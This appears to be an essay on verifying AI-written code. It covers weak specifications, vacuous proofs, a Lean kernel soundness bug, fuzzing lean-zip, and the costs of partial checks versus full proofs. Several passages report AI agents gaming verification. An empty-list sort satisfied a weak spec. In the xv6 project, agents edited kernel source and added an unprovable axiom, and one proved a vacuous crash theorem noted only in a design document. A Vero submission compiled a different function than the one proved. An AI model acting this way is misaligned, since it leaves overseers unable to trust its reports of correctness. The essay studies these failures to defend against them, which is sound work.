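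ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives a practical example from a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format. The decoder builds a table from the probabilities of the symbols in a file. Each entry holds a symbol, a number of bits to read and a base number, and adding the bits to the base number gives the next entry to use. The standard supplies three sample tables for testing. The post's author had language models prove four properties for all probabilities instead:

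- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of entries.
- Every step leads to an entry that exists.
- For any symbol in use and any target entry, exactly one of the symbol's entries leads there.

In a 16-entry example, the symbol B has five entries, which lead to entries 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. These ranges cover the whole table without overlapping. A fast decoder relies on this property, and checking three sample tables cannot establish it for every file.

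The sample tables are still useful because the proof covers only the four stated properties, though it does so for every input. Each sample gives the complete expected output for one input. The theorem applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always reported failure would satisfy it. Swapping two entries would also leave all four properties true, but the table would no longer match the one the standard prescribes, and the decoder would misread files. Comparing the output with the samples could catch either mistake.

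### A sort that returns nothing

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write code and proofs for them. One task calls for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification requires the result to be in order and adds a condition for every number x:

$$x \in \mathit{result} \;\Leftrightarrow\; \bigl(x \in \mathit{input} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{count}(x, \mathit{result}) = 1\bigr)$$

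A model submitted a function that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof. Suppose the input contains a 5. The left side of the condition is false because the result is empty, and the right side is false because 5 occurs in the result zero times, not once. The two sides agree, so the condition holds, and an empty list is trivially in order. The condition also holds for any number the function leaves out. For the input [5, 3, 5], the specification accepts [], [3] and [5] as well as the correct answer, [3, 5].

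The fix is to require separately that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and that no number occurs twice. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) describes a generated specification that does this for a similar task. Running the code once would also have exposed the problem, since a comment in the task's file gives a sample input whose answer has six numbers.

Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications behind them were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. People introduced some of these faults, and models introduced others when translating the specifications. The benchmark is over a year old, but a stronger model would not necessarily do better on a faulty specification, because a wrong answer such as the empty list can still satisfy it.

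de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that a program can be written to fit its tests but that "a proof cannot be gamed". De Moura created Lean and has an interest in its adoption. The claim is right about the theorem, which no special-casing of inputs can get around. The empty list shows how a program can exploit the specification instead.

### Three ways for "verified" to fail

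*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "verified", which it calls surfaces. Acceptance means that the verifier approves the code. Binding means that the proof refers to a separately written specification. Fidelity means that this specification captures what the user wanted.

To measure binding, they reproduced a published method for generating Python programs by way of Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. In this table, the last two columns are percentages of the accepted programs:

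| Benchmark | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition | Postcondition refers to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the method's prompt had none either. It listed expected results as run-time tests, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification. Dafny still proved that these programs terminate, among other things, but not that they return the right answers. Most of them did, since 92.6% of all the HumanEval samples passed the benchmark's basic tests. The problem was the label, which counted programs as successes even when Dafny had proved almost nothing about them.

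The last column overstates the problem a little. A method with the postcondition `r == 2 * x` fails the binding test because the postcondition doesn't refer to a separate specification, even though it describes exactly what the method should do. The test also passes a postcondition that refers to an empty specification. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and the share of programs without any postcondition is the clearer result.

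To test fidelity, the researchers used their own system, which rejects any component whose proof does not refer to a specification. It generated Rust programs for two benchmarks. Among the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests in the first benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed in the second. To show how a verified program can fail, they give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list. If its specification requires only that the result not be negative, the function can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still satisfy it.

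Some of those failures may have other causes, such as a mistake in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests. Correct code can also come with a poor contract. In the second benchmark, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed checks of the contract itself.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *VerusEval*, which examined 13,716 generated Rust files with contracts and proofs. Only 42.3% of the files that the verifier Verus accepted passed three further checks of the contract without a warning. One accepted contract, for a function that picks a shortest list from a collection, fixed the length of the result but did not require it to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

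Not every warning indicates a bad contract. One of the three checks compares each contract with a reference, and it can raise a warning just because a proof attempt failed or because the reference itself is faulty. Reviewers judged 36 of 61 suspicious-looking references to be probably faulty. After the researchers repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

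### Specifications copied from faulty code

These experiments mostly concern contracts for code that a model wrote itself. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, asked what happens when the code is already wrong. They took 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Three models received the English problem and the program, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, Frama-C's contract language. Frama-C's WP plug-in then tried to prove that the program met the specification, an attempt that should fail when the program is faulty and the specification is good.

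One problem defines a shape that starts as a single cell and grows by 4(n − 1) cells at step n. The correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and WP proved it immediately. When it also saw the problem, it wrote down the step-by-step definition instead. The two agree, because

$$2(n-1)(n-2) + 1 + 4(n-1) = 2n(n-1) + 1$$

but WP could not find the required induction, so the check of this correct program failed. The copied formula was easier to prove and much less informative. Had the programmer forgotten the "+ 1", a postcondition copied from the code would have omitted it too, and the proof would still have succeeded.

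Across the three models, 185 of 2,709 attempts on faulty programs ended in a successful proof. In 111 of these, the specification had followed the faulty code, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the error. Wang and colleagues separated the two groups by running test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human reviewers, but the total of 185 does not depend on that method.

Their counts also indicate how much a pass is worth:

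| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | How much likelier a pass is for correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 2.0 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 6.9 times |

If half of all programs are faulty, a program that passes with a specification from GPT-5.5 has about a 13% chance of being faulty. With a specification from GPT-5.4-mini, the chance is 39%. The study also had the model reason about the program in English and give a verdict. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs this way and 6.4% of the faulty ones. It was therefore about 14 times as likely to approve a correct program as a faulty one, which makes its informal approval better evidence than the formal proof, although the informal method used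 over four times as much text.

In this setting, a failed proof is little evidence that a program is faulty. Proofs failed for most correct programs too, and each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty ones. Letting GPT-5.5 revise its specifications after seeing the verifier's output raised its successes on correct programs from 110 to 166, but the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs fell from 256 to 251. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so current systems may do better.

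### What lean-zip's theorem says

A specification can also be true, strong and still narrower than it looks. In an experiment that de Moura describes, Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Its main theorem states that, for any data d under one gigabyte and any compression level ℓ,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d, \ell)) = \mathrm{ok}(d)$$

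so decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The one-gigabyte limit came from the way the model built its proof. A later version that Lean published replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

No set of tests could establish that `decompress(compress(d)) = d` for every file d, and a compressor that corrupts data is worse than none. But the equation would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, which would save no space, or if `compress` used a private format that no other program can read. The swapped SSH key could have passed a round-trip test like this.

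Requiring the program to use the published format would exclude the private one. To make that requirement precise, Senjak (2018) wrote a mathematical specification of DEFLATE, the format at the core of zlib, in the theorem prover Coq. Following DEFLATE would still not require any compression. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* explains that the standard mainly covers decompression, and that any output which decompresses to the right data complies. DEFLATE lets a compressor store data uncompressed, so a program that only did this could satisfy both the round-trip theorem and the standard. For lean-zip, the evidence of compatibility with zlib comes from the tests.

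The round-trip theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed. It does not cover how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file, which is the case that matters most for security.

### What 105 million runs found

In April 2026, a researcher tested lean-zip on such files by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how the researcher gave Claude the code without its theorems and documentation, so that the code's reputation would not discourage the agent. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and found no memory faults in the proved code but two bugs elsewhere.

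One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so for the largest possible n the sum wraps around:

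$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and a fix was pending when the post appeared. A proof in Lean assumes that the runtime behaves correctly, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the bug.

The clean result for the proved code is good evidence of memory safety, but the experiment did little to test the round-trip theorem. The fuzzers and the tools that ran with them look for crashes and memory errors, many of which Lean's type system already prevents in ordinary Lean code.

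Earlier studies had also found bugs in the unverified code and assumptions around a proof. The same post describes a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, in which random testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the proved optimisation stages. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly about the interfaces between verified and unverified code.

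### When the proof checker is wrong

Lean's kernel is the small program that checks every step of a proof. De Moura argues that people need to trust only this kernel, not the model that wrote the proof, and that independent versions of the kernel can check one another.

That defence failed in July 2026, when a public repository offered a forged Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the proof and reported no unproved assumptions. In certain nested data types, the kernel did not check that an expression extracting a field from a structure named the right kind of structure. With some further work, an attacker could use this flaw to make the kernel treat a value of one type as another and derive a contradiction.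 Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and Brossard used this one to prove that 0 = 1.

A researcher traced the bug on 28 July. De Moura submitted a fix the same day, and it was in Lean's nightly builds on 29 July. When Brossard published the advisory on 2 August, no stable release contained the fix.

The bug casts little doubt on ordinary proofs, because exploiting it took a purpose-built program running inside Lean as it checked the project. The risk is greater when a model writes the proofs and acceptance counts as success. De Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and expects more cases. Brossard recommends rechecking important proofs with a repaired kernel.

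A model doesn't usually need a kernel bug to fake a proof, because Dafny and Lean both have commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to scan every submission for these commands. They also prevented the models from editing the specification, since a model could otherwise replace a postcondition with `true`, which is easy to prove.

### How much narrower are the gaps?

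A sceptic could say that full proofs have the same weaknesses as bounded checks, in the specification, the surroundings and the tools. That is true, but the weaknesses differ in size:

| | Bounded check | Deductive proof |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | Up to the bound, unless the unwinding assertions hold | Any number of iterations |
| Inputs | Those the harness allows | Those the precondition allows, which verified callers must prove they respect |
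| Property | Often only runtime errors | Whatever the postcondition states |
| Surroundings | Stubs, often unproved | Contracts, proved for code inside the proof and assumed for the rest |
| Tools | Model checker, solver and compiler | Verifier or kernel, compiler and runtime |

The last row depends on the tool. Lean's kernel is a few thousand lines of code, but Dafny users have to trust a large verifier and its solver, so Dafny may be no better than CBMC in this respect.

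The location of the bugs is a stronger argument for full proofs. The researchers' unit proofs missed about a quarter of the known memory defects, and the missed defects were in functions the proofs covered. In lean-zip, CompCert and the three distributed systems, the reported bugs were in unproved code or in assumptions, so a reviewer of such a system knows where to look first. However, these are case studies and do not give a comparable detection rate.

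The argument also needs a specification that somebody has checked. If the model that wrote the code also writes the contract, the proof can cover every input and still establish very little, as it did for most of the accepted HumanEval programs. In that case, a bounded check against a contract that a person has reviewed may be better evidence.

Even a reviewed contract can omit a requirement. The one for `copy_name` allows 31 bytes of text, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding for international text, a letter such as "é" takes two bytes. If the limit falls between those two bytes, the function keeps the first and drops the second, so the stored name ends in an incomplete letter even though all three obligations hold.

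## When is a partial check worth its cost compared with a full proof?

A bounded check of `copy_name` needs a short harness. A full proof also needs a contract, a loop invariant and someone to decide whether the copy may end partway through a multi-byte character such as "é". Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing the proof, but they have done less to reduce the work of deciding what to prove.

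### What partial checks cost

Two measurements of how fast people verify code with hand-written unit proofs differ by a factor of 16. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* cites a report from Amazon Web Services that a new engineer took a month to verify 1,500 lines of code, or about 75 lines per working day. The study's own unit proofs took a median of 72 minutes each and an average of 82 or 87 minutes (the paper gives both figures). The median proof covered 185 lines, from which the researchers extrapolate a rate of about 1,200 lines per day.

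Part of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The researchers timed only the last 21 of their 73 proofs, after they had plenty of practice, and left out setting up the build for each operating system. Amazon's engineers also refined their environment models with the developers until both groups accepted them as accurate, whereas the researchers added assumptions only where CBMC reported a violation. A team planning its first project should probably plan for something closer to Amazon's figure.

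The time needed to write a unit proof also varies a lot between functions. For one 412-line function, modelling the unknown variables and called functions took over four hours. But once a unit proof exists, CBMC can rerun it in about a minute on average.

A partial check by an agent costs a few dollars. AutoSOUP averaged $3.00 in model fees and 2.2 hours per component, or $5.90 and 6.1 hours when it included neighbouring source files. On a random selection of functions, it averaged $1.80 and 45 minutes. Amusuo and colleagues calculated these averages from successful runs only, and the fees exclude the cost of having people review the reported violations. Refining the environment model took about 70% of the money, and the human writers also spent much of their time on this step. Sun and colleagues put BMC-Agent's cost at about $0.15 per function, which is not directly comparable with AutoSOUP's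 cost per component because a component usually contains several functions.

The coding agent Codex cost only $0.80 per component. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, Codex cost about $2.70 for each known vulnerability it exposed and AutoSOUP about $4.30. AutoSOUP cost about $125 more over the 57 functions but exposed 23 more vulnerabilities. The extra cost was roughly $5.50 for each additional vulnerability, which is a low price for code that faces attackers.

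### What full proofs cost

The best-known proof by hand is of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers reported in 2009 that proving roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including the time spent building the tools they needed. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* also cites a survey in which most formal verification projects took more than a year.

In 2026, two MIT researchers verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how they used the coding agent Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proof.

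The main theorem limits which bytes can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The proof had to cover several processors running at once, interrupts, the disk, power failures, the shell and the `echo` program. The theorem is about the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It does not guarantee that the system ever prints anything, or that one process cannot read another's secrets.

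The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in `grep`, the text-search program. `grep` reads its input into a buffer of 1,024 bytes. If a line filled 1,023 of them, the program requested zero more bytes from the kernel, received zero, and treated this as the end of the file, so it stopped without searching the rest. A check for runtime errors would have passed this code. Several of the kernel bugs were races between processors, which standard bounded model checkers do not model.

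The project cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus rented cloud machines. That is about 45 cents per line of xv6, but it leaves out the researchers' time. They typed 6,058 prompts, about 59 per day. If each of them spent half of the roughly 73 working days on the project, at $800 per day, their time would have cost about $58,000, or 20 times the subscriptions. The flat subscription fee also doesn't reflect how much computing the agents used. They read 171.8 billion tokens from the prompt cache, and even at an assumed ten cents per million, those tokens alone would cost about $17,000. The agents ran for at least 2,153 hours, with about 9% of the session records missing.

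A benchmark gives a price for smaller programs. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave coding agents 43 software repositories translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications already written. The agents had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove that it met every specification. Dividing each agent's total bill, failures included, by the number of repositories it fully solved gives these prices:

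| Agent | Total cost | Repositories solved (of 43) | Cost per solved repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | $2,865 | 27 | $106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,983 | 8 | $248 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $633 | 2 | $317 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | $928 | 2 | $464 |

The agent with the largest total bill cost the least per solved repository. Per proved specification, it cost $1.21, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.23. Opus proved 1,610 specifications but seldom finished a whole repository, and Ye and colleagues argue that a repository with even one unproved specification may still contain a bug.

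The SPARK project's figures are for a partial check rather than a full proof. Philipp reports about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees for three modules: ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype. In all three, GNATprove established only the absence of runtime errors, though with no bound on loop iterations. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks to reach the same level by hand. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but calls the comparison illustrative because it rests on one module. The swapped SSH key and the faulty FrodoKEM encoder were both in these modules.

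### Why the prices are hard to compare

| Work | What it established | Reported cost | Missing from the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit proofs by hand, *Do Unit Proofs Work?* | Memory safety within bounds | 82–87 minutes per proof | Practice, set-up for each system |
| AutoSOUP, Amusuo and colleagues | Memory safety within bounds | $3.00 and 2.2 hours per component | Failed runs, review of reports |
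| SPARK modules, Philipp | No runtime errors, any number of iterations | 16 hours and €150 for three modules | Building up the agent's instructions |
| Lean repositories, Ye and colleagues | All the supplied specifications | $106 per solved repository | Writing the specifications |
| xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich | Console behaviour, kernel safety | Under $3,000 and 102 days | The researchers' pay, cloud machines |

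Figures for a component, a module and a repository are hard to compare because these units contain different amounts of code. Counting by line doesn't fix this, since a line of a file system is harder to verify than a line that copies a field. The people doing the verification also differ in skill. The xv6 researchers could design the structure of a concurrent proof, which they found the agents could not do well, and few companies employ anyone who can.

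The specification makes the biggest difference to the cost of a full proof. For memory safety, the language supplies it. For the Lean repositories, people spent several hours to a few days on each one, mostly reviewing translations and specifications, and used about $60 in model fees. The best agent's proof attempts cost an average of $67 per repository, so one day of a curator's time, at an assumed $800, would cost about 12 times as much as the proof attempt. Any resulting proof is also about the Lean code, but thirty of the repositories began as Python libraries whose users still run the Python.

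### A rule for deciding

A check is worth adding if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. The expected loss from a defect is the chance that it ships multiplied by the damage it would do.

Let M be the expected loss from memory and other runtime errors, and F the expected loss from wrong results. A partial check prevents a share d of M and costs C₁. It pays if

$$d\,M > C_1$$

A full proof costs C₂ and prevents a share e of whatever loss is left. After a partial check, (1 − d)M and all of F remain, so adding the proof pays if

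$$e\,\bigl[(1-d)\,M + F\bigr] > C_2$$

It would be a mistake to credit the proof with the whole of M, because the cheaper check has already removed most of it.

The next table applies the rule to three pieces of code. Every dollar figure, including the $100 cost of an hour of a person's time, is invented to show the method. The partial check prevents 70% of the loss from runtime errors, which is close to the measured detection rates. For the cryptographic routine it prevents 90%, because the loops have fixed lengths and the bound excludes nothing. A full proof prevents 90% of the remaining loss, a figure that nobody has measured.

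| | Throwaway script | Network parser | Cryptographic routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from runtime errors (M) | $2 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss from wrong results (F) | $10 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Loss that a partial check prevents | $1.40 | $14,000 | $9,000 |
| Cost of the partial check | $30 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Further loss that a full proof prevents | $10.80 | $5,850 | $9,900 |
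| Cost of the full proof | $200 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Decision | Neither | Partial check only | Both |

**The script** renames some files once, on a copy of the folder. A model could check it for a few dollars, but a person would spend longer reading the result than the script is worth. Looking at the renamed files is the better check. (The further loss for the script assumes no partial check, since nobody would run one.)

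**The parser** reads packets from the internet. Its M is based on a 20% chance of a memory defect that would cost $100,000. The partial check would still pay for itself if that chance were only 1.5%. The full proof would cost about $2,000 more than the further losses it would prevent, but a fairly small change would reverse the decision. For example, if a breach cost $200,000, the proof would prevent $11,250 in further losses.

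The team could also prove only the absence of runtime errors, for any number of iterations, and use tests to check the parser's results. This would help because most of the loss that remains after the partial check comes from runtime errors beyond its bounds and assumptions. At the rate Philipp reports, about five hours of supervision and €50 per module, this proof would cost around $600 and prevent up to $5,400 in losses. That rate applies to code that an agent writes in SPARK from the start, and adapting an existing C parser could take much longer.

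For **the cryptographic routine**, F is the loss that remains after the routine has passed the official test examples. F might have been $50,000 before those cheap tests, and using that figure would overstate the value of the full proof, which would seem to prevent almost $46,000 in losses instead of $9,900.

The calculation assumes the proof succeeds. The best agent in Vero finished 27 of 43 repositories, or 63%. If the attempt on the cryptographic routine had the same chance of success, its expected benefit would fall to about $6,200, barely above the cost. This estimate is a little pessimistic, since a failed attempt can still find bugs.

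### What moves the answer

If every loop has a fixed limit that the bound can reach, an unbounded proof adds little assurance about runtime errors, so F must justify the effort of producing it.

Hostile input raises both M and the value of closing the small gaps that a partial check leaves. A parser may mishandle one packet in a billion. Ordinary traffic might never contain that packet, but an attacker looks for it and sends it repeatedly.

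A short specification, such as "decompressing returns the original", can rule out many errors. A tax calculation may have no description shorter than the program, so a team could end up writing the same rules twice, with the same misreading in both versions. A short specification can also leave out something the user wants. In five of the Vero runs, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This let them prove all 250 specifications instead of 201, but the new code was less efficient, and no specification required speed.

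The xv6 proof covers one exact binary, so any edit moves addresses and breaks proofs. The researchers updated the proof for a new version of the source 26 times and measured 25 of those updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the new source contained an extra check, which meant the specification had to change too. Together, the measured updates used only 1.8% of the agents' time.

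These figures weaken the old objection that proofs cannot be kept current as code changes, but they come from a kernel that changed mainly through bug fixes. New features would require more changes to specifications, which were the slowest part of the project because strengthening one guarantee could affect many files.

For the cryptographic routine, the benefit exceeds the cost by $3,900. If re-proving took half an hour of a person's time, or $50, that margin would pay for re-proving after 78 edits. The true number is higher because re-proving can also catch new defects that the edits introduce. Rerunning a unit proof is cheaper, but it can pass after an edit elsewhere has made one of its assumptions false. If a new caller gives `copy_name` a 16-byte buffer, the old harness still passes, but a proof that includes the caller fails.

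### Do cheap proofs make partial checks obsolete?

The case for replacing partial checks with full proofs is stronger than it was a year ago. People accepted compromises such as bounds, stubs and narrow properties because full proofs took years. If an agent can produce a full proof for a small repository for about $100, a team could skip those compromises. Newer models than those in the table are already available. The xv6 project also shows that proofs can cover code with threads and devices.

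Agents now also write many of the specifications inside a proof. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds contracts and loop invariants to existing C programs and may edit only these annotations. When a proof fails, the system can strengthen the contract of a called function instead of repeatedly repairing the place where the failure appeared. It proved 604 of 811 target properties, compared with 523 for the best earlier system.

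However, the benchmark supplied the goals, and SpecAgent filled in the steps between each program and its goal. The xv6 proof divides the work in a similar way. It contains 85,030 lines of specifications for individual functions and related definitions. The researchers did not have to trust most of these, because Rocq would reject the proof of the main theorem if they did not fit together. People still have to check the main theorem's statement, which depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions, plus the model of the processor.

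Someone also has to watch how the agents reach their goal. While trying to prove that xv6 allocates file records safely, an agent first changed the kernel's source to make the proof easier. On another attempt, it added a claim it needed as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. The claim was unprovable because of a bug elsewhere in the file system that the agent had not noticed. The researchers caught the axiom because an automatic report listed every assumption behind the main theorem.

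The researchers nearly missed a worse case. The agents had proved a theorem meant to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that every reboot started with a fresh disk, so it established nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

An agent can pass the proof checker and every test without proving that the code that runs is correct. During the development of Vero, one submission defined a shortest-path function as returning whatever answer satisfies the specification, which made the proof trivial. It then used a Lean feature that makes the compiled program run a different function, in this case a real shortest-path algorithm. The program's output matched the reference on all 20,440 test graphs, but the theorem did not cover the algorithm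 that ran. Ye and colleagues now reject any submission that uses this feature in its code.

Some parts of a program also lie outside what the proof tool can handle. In the SPARK collection, network sockets and the source of random numbers are accessed through wrappers that GNATprove does not examine. The Vero benchmark contains almost no concurrent protocols, because they were too hard to translate into Lean projects of moderate size. The xv6 researchers did cover concurrency and devices, but the agents first had to write 265,349 lines of proof that are not specific to xv6. A proof of another kernel could reuse much of that work, but a proof of a web application that depends on a closed payment service could not.

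Cheap proofs are therefore likely to replace partial checks first for small, self-contained code with a short, trusted specification, such as data formats and cryptography. Most generated code has no such specification. For that code, a $3 check of the language's own rules still provides evidence, and it costs less than a full proof, which requires someone to write and review a specification of what the program is for.

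### Finding the counterexample before attempting the proof

Partial checks can also reduce the work of a full proof. Suppose a model writes `i < 30` instead of `i < 31` in `copy_name`. A deductive verifier fails to prove the postcondition. The cause could be the code, a weak invariant or a solver that stopped without an answer, and an agent may spend hours improving an invariant for a false theorem. A bounded checker given the same postcondition returns a string of 31 characters whose last character is missing from the copy. After the fix, the team can keep the contract, add the invariant and prove the function for strings of every length.

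This order works well because both tools use the same contract. The bounded check takes little effort and tests the contract as well as the code, since a counterexample may show that the contract requires something nobody wants. The bounded check would not have helped with the xv6 allocation bug, which was a race between two processes.

Philipp built a similar order into the agents' instructions. Each agent writes executable tests, then the contracts, then the code and its loop invariants, and runs the tests before GNATprove. When a condition remains unproved, the agent first decides whether the likely cause is a bug, a missing contract or a limit of the prover, and tries quick repairs before giving the solvers more time. The loop also includes official test examples and connections to independent programs.

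A partial check can also cover what a proof leaves unfinished. One Vero repository, a digital piggy bank on a blockchain, has 23 specifications. All eight combinations of agent and task proved the same 17 and failed on the same six. Each of the 17 describes a single operation, such as an attempt by someone other than the owner to smash the piggy bank. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach, so proving them requires induction over operation sequences of any length. A team could keep the 17 proofs and check the other six for all sequences of up to, say, five operations.

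Tests can also check a proof's assumptions. The xv6 theorem relies on a model of the processor and devices, so the researchers wrote 77 small test programs and compared the model with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor. They found 35 differences. Most were harmless to xv6, but one affected the proof. In the model, the disk always completed requests in the order it received them, which the emulator's disk sometimes did not do. The proof therefore might not have held for a real disk. The researchers changed the model to allow any order, and then had to repair the proof of the disk driver.
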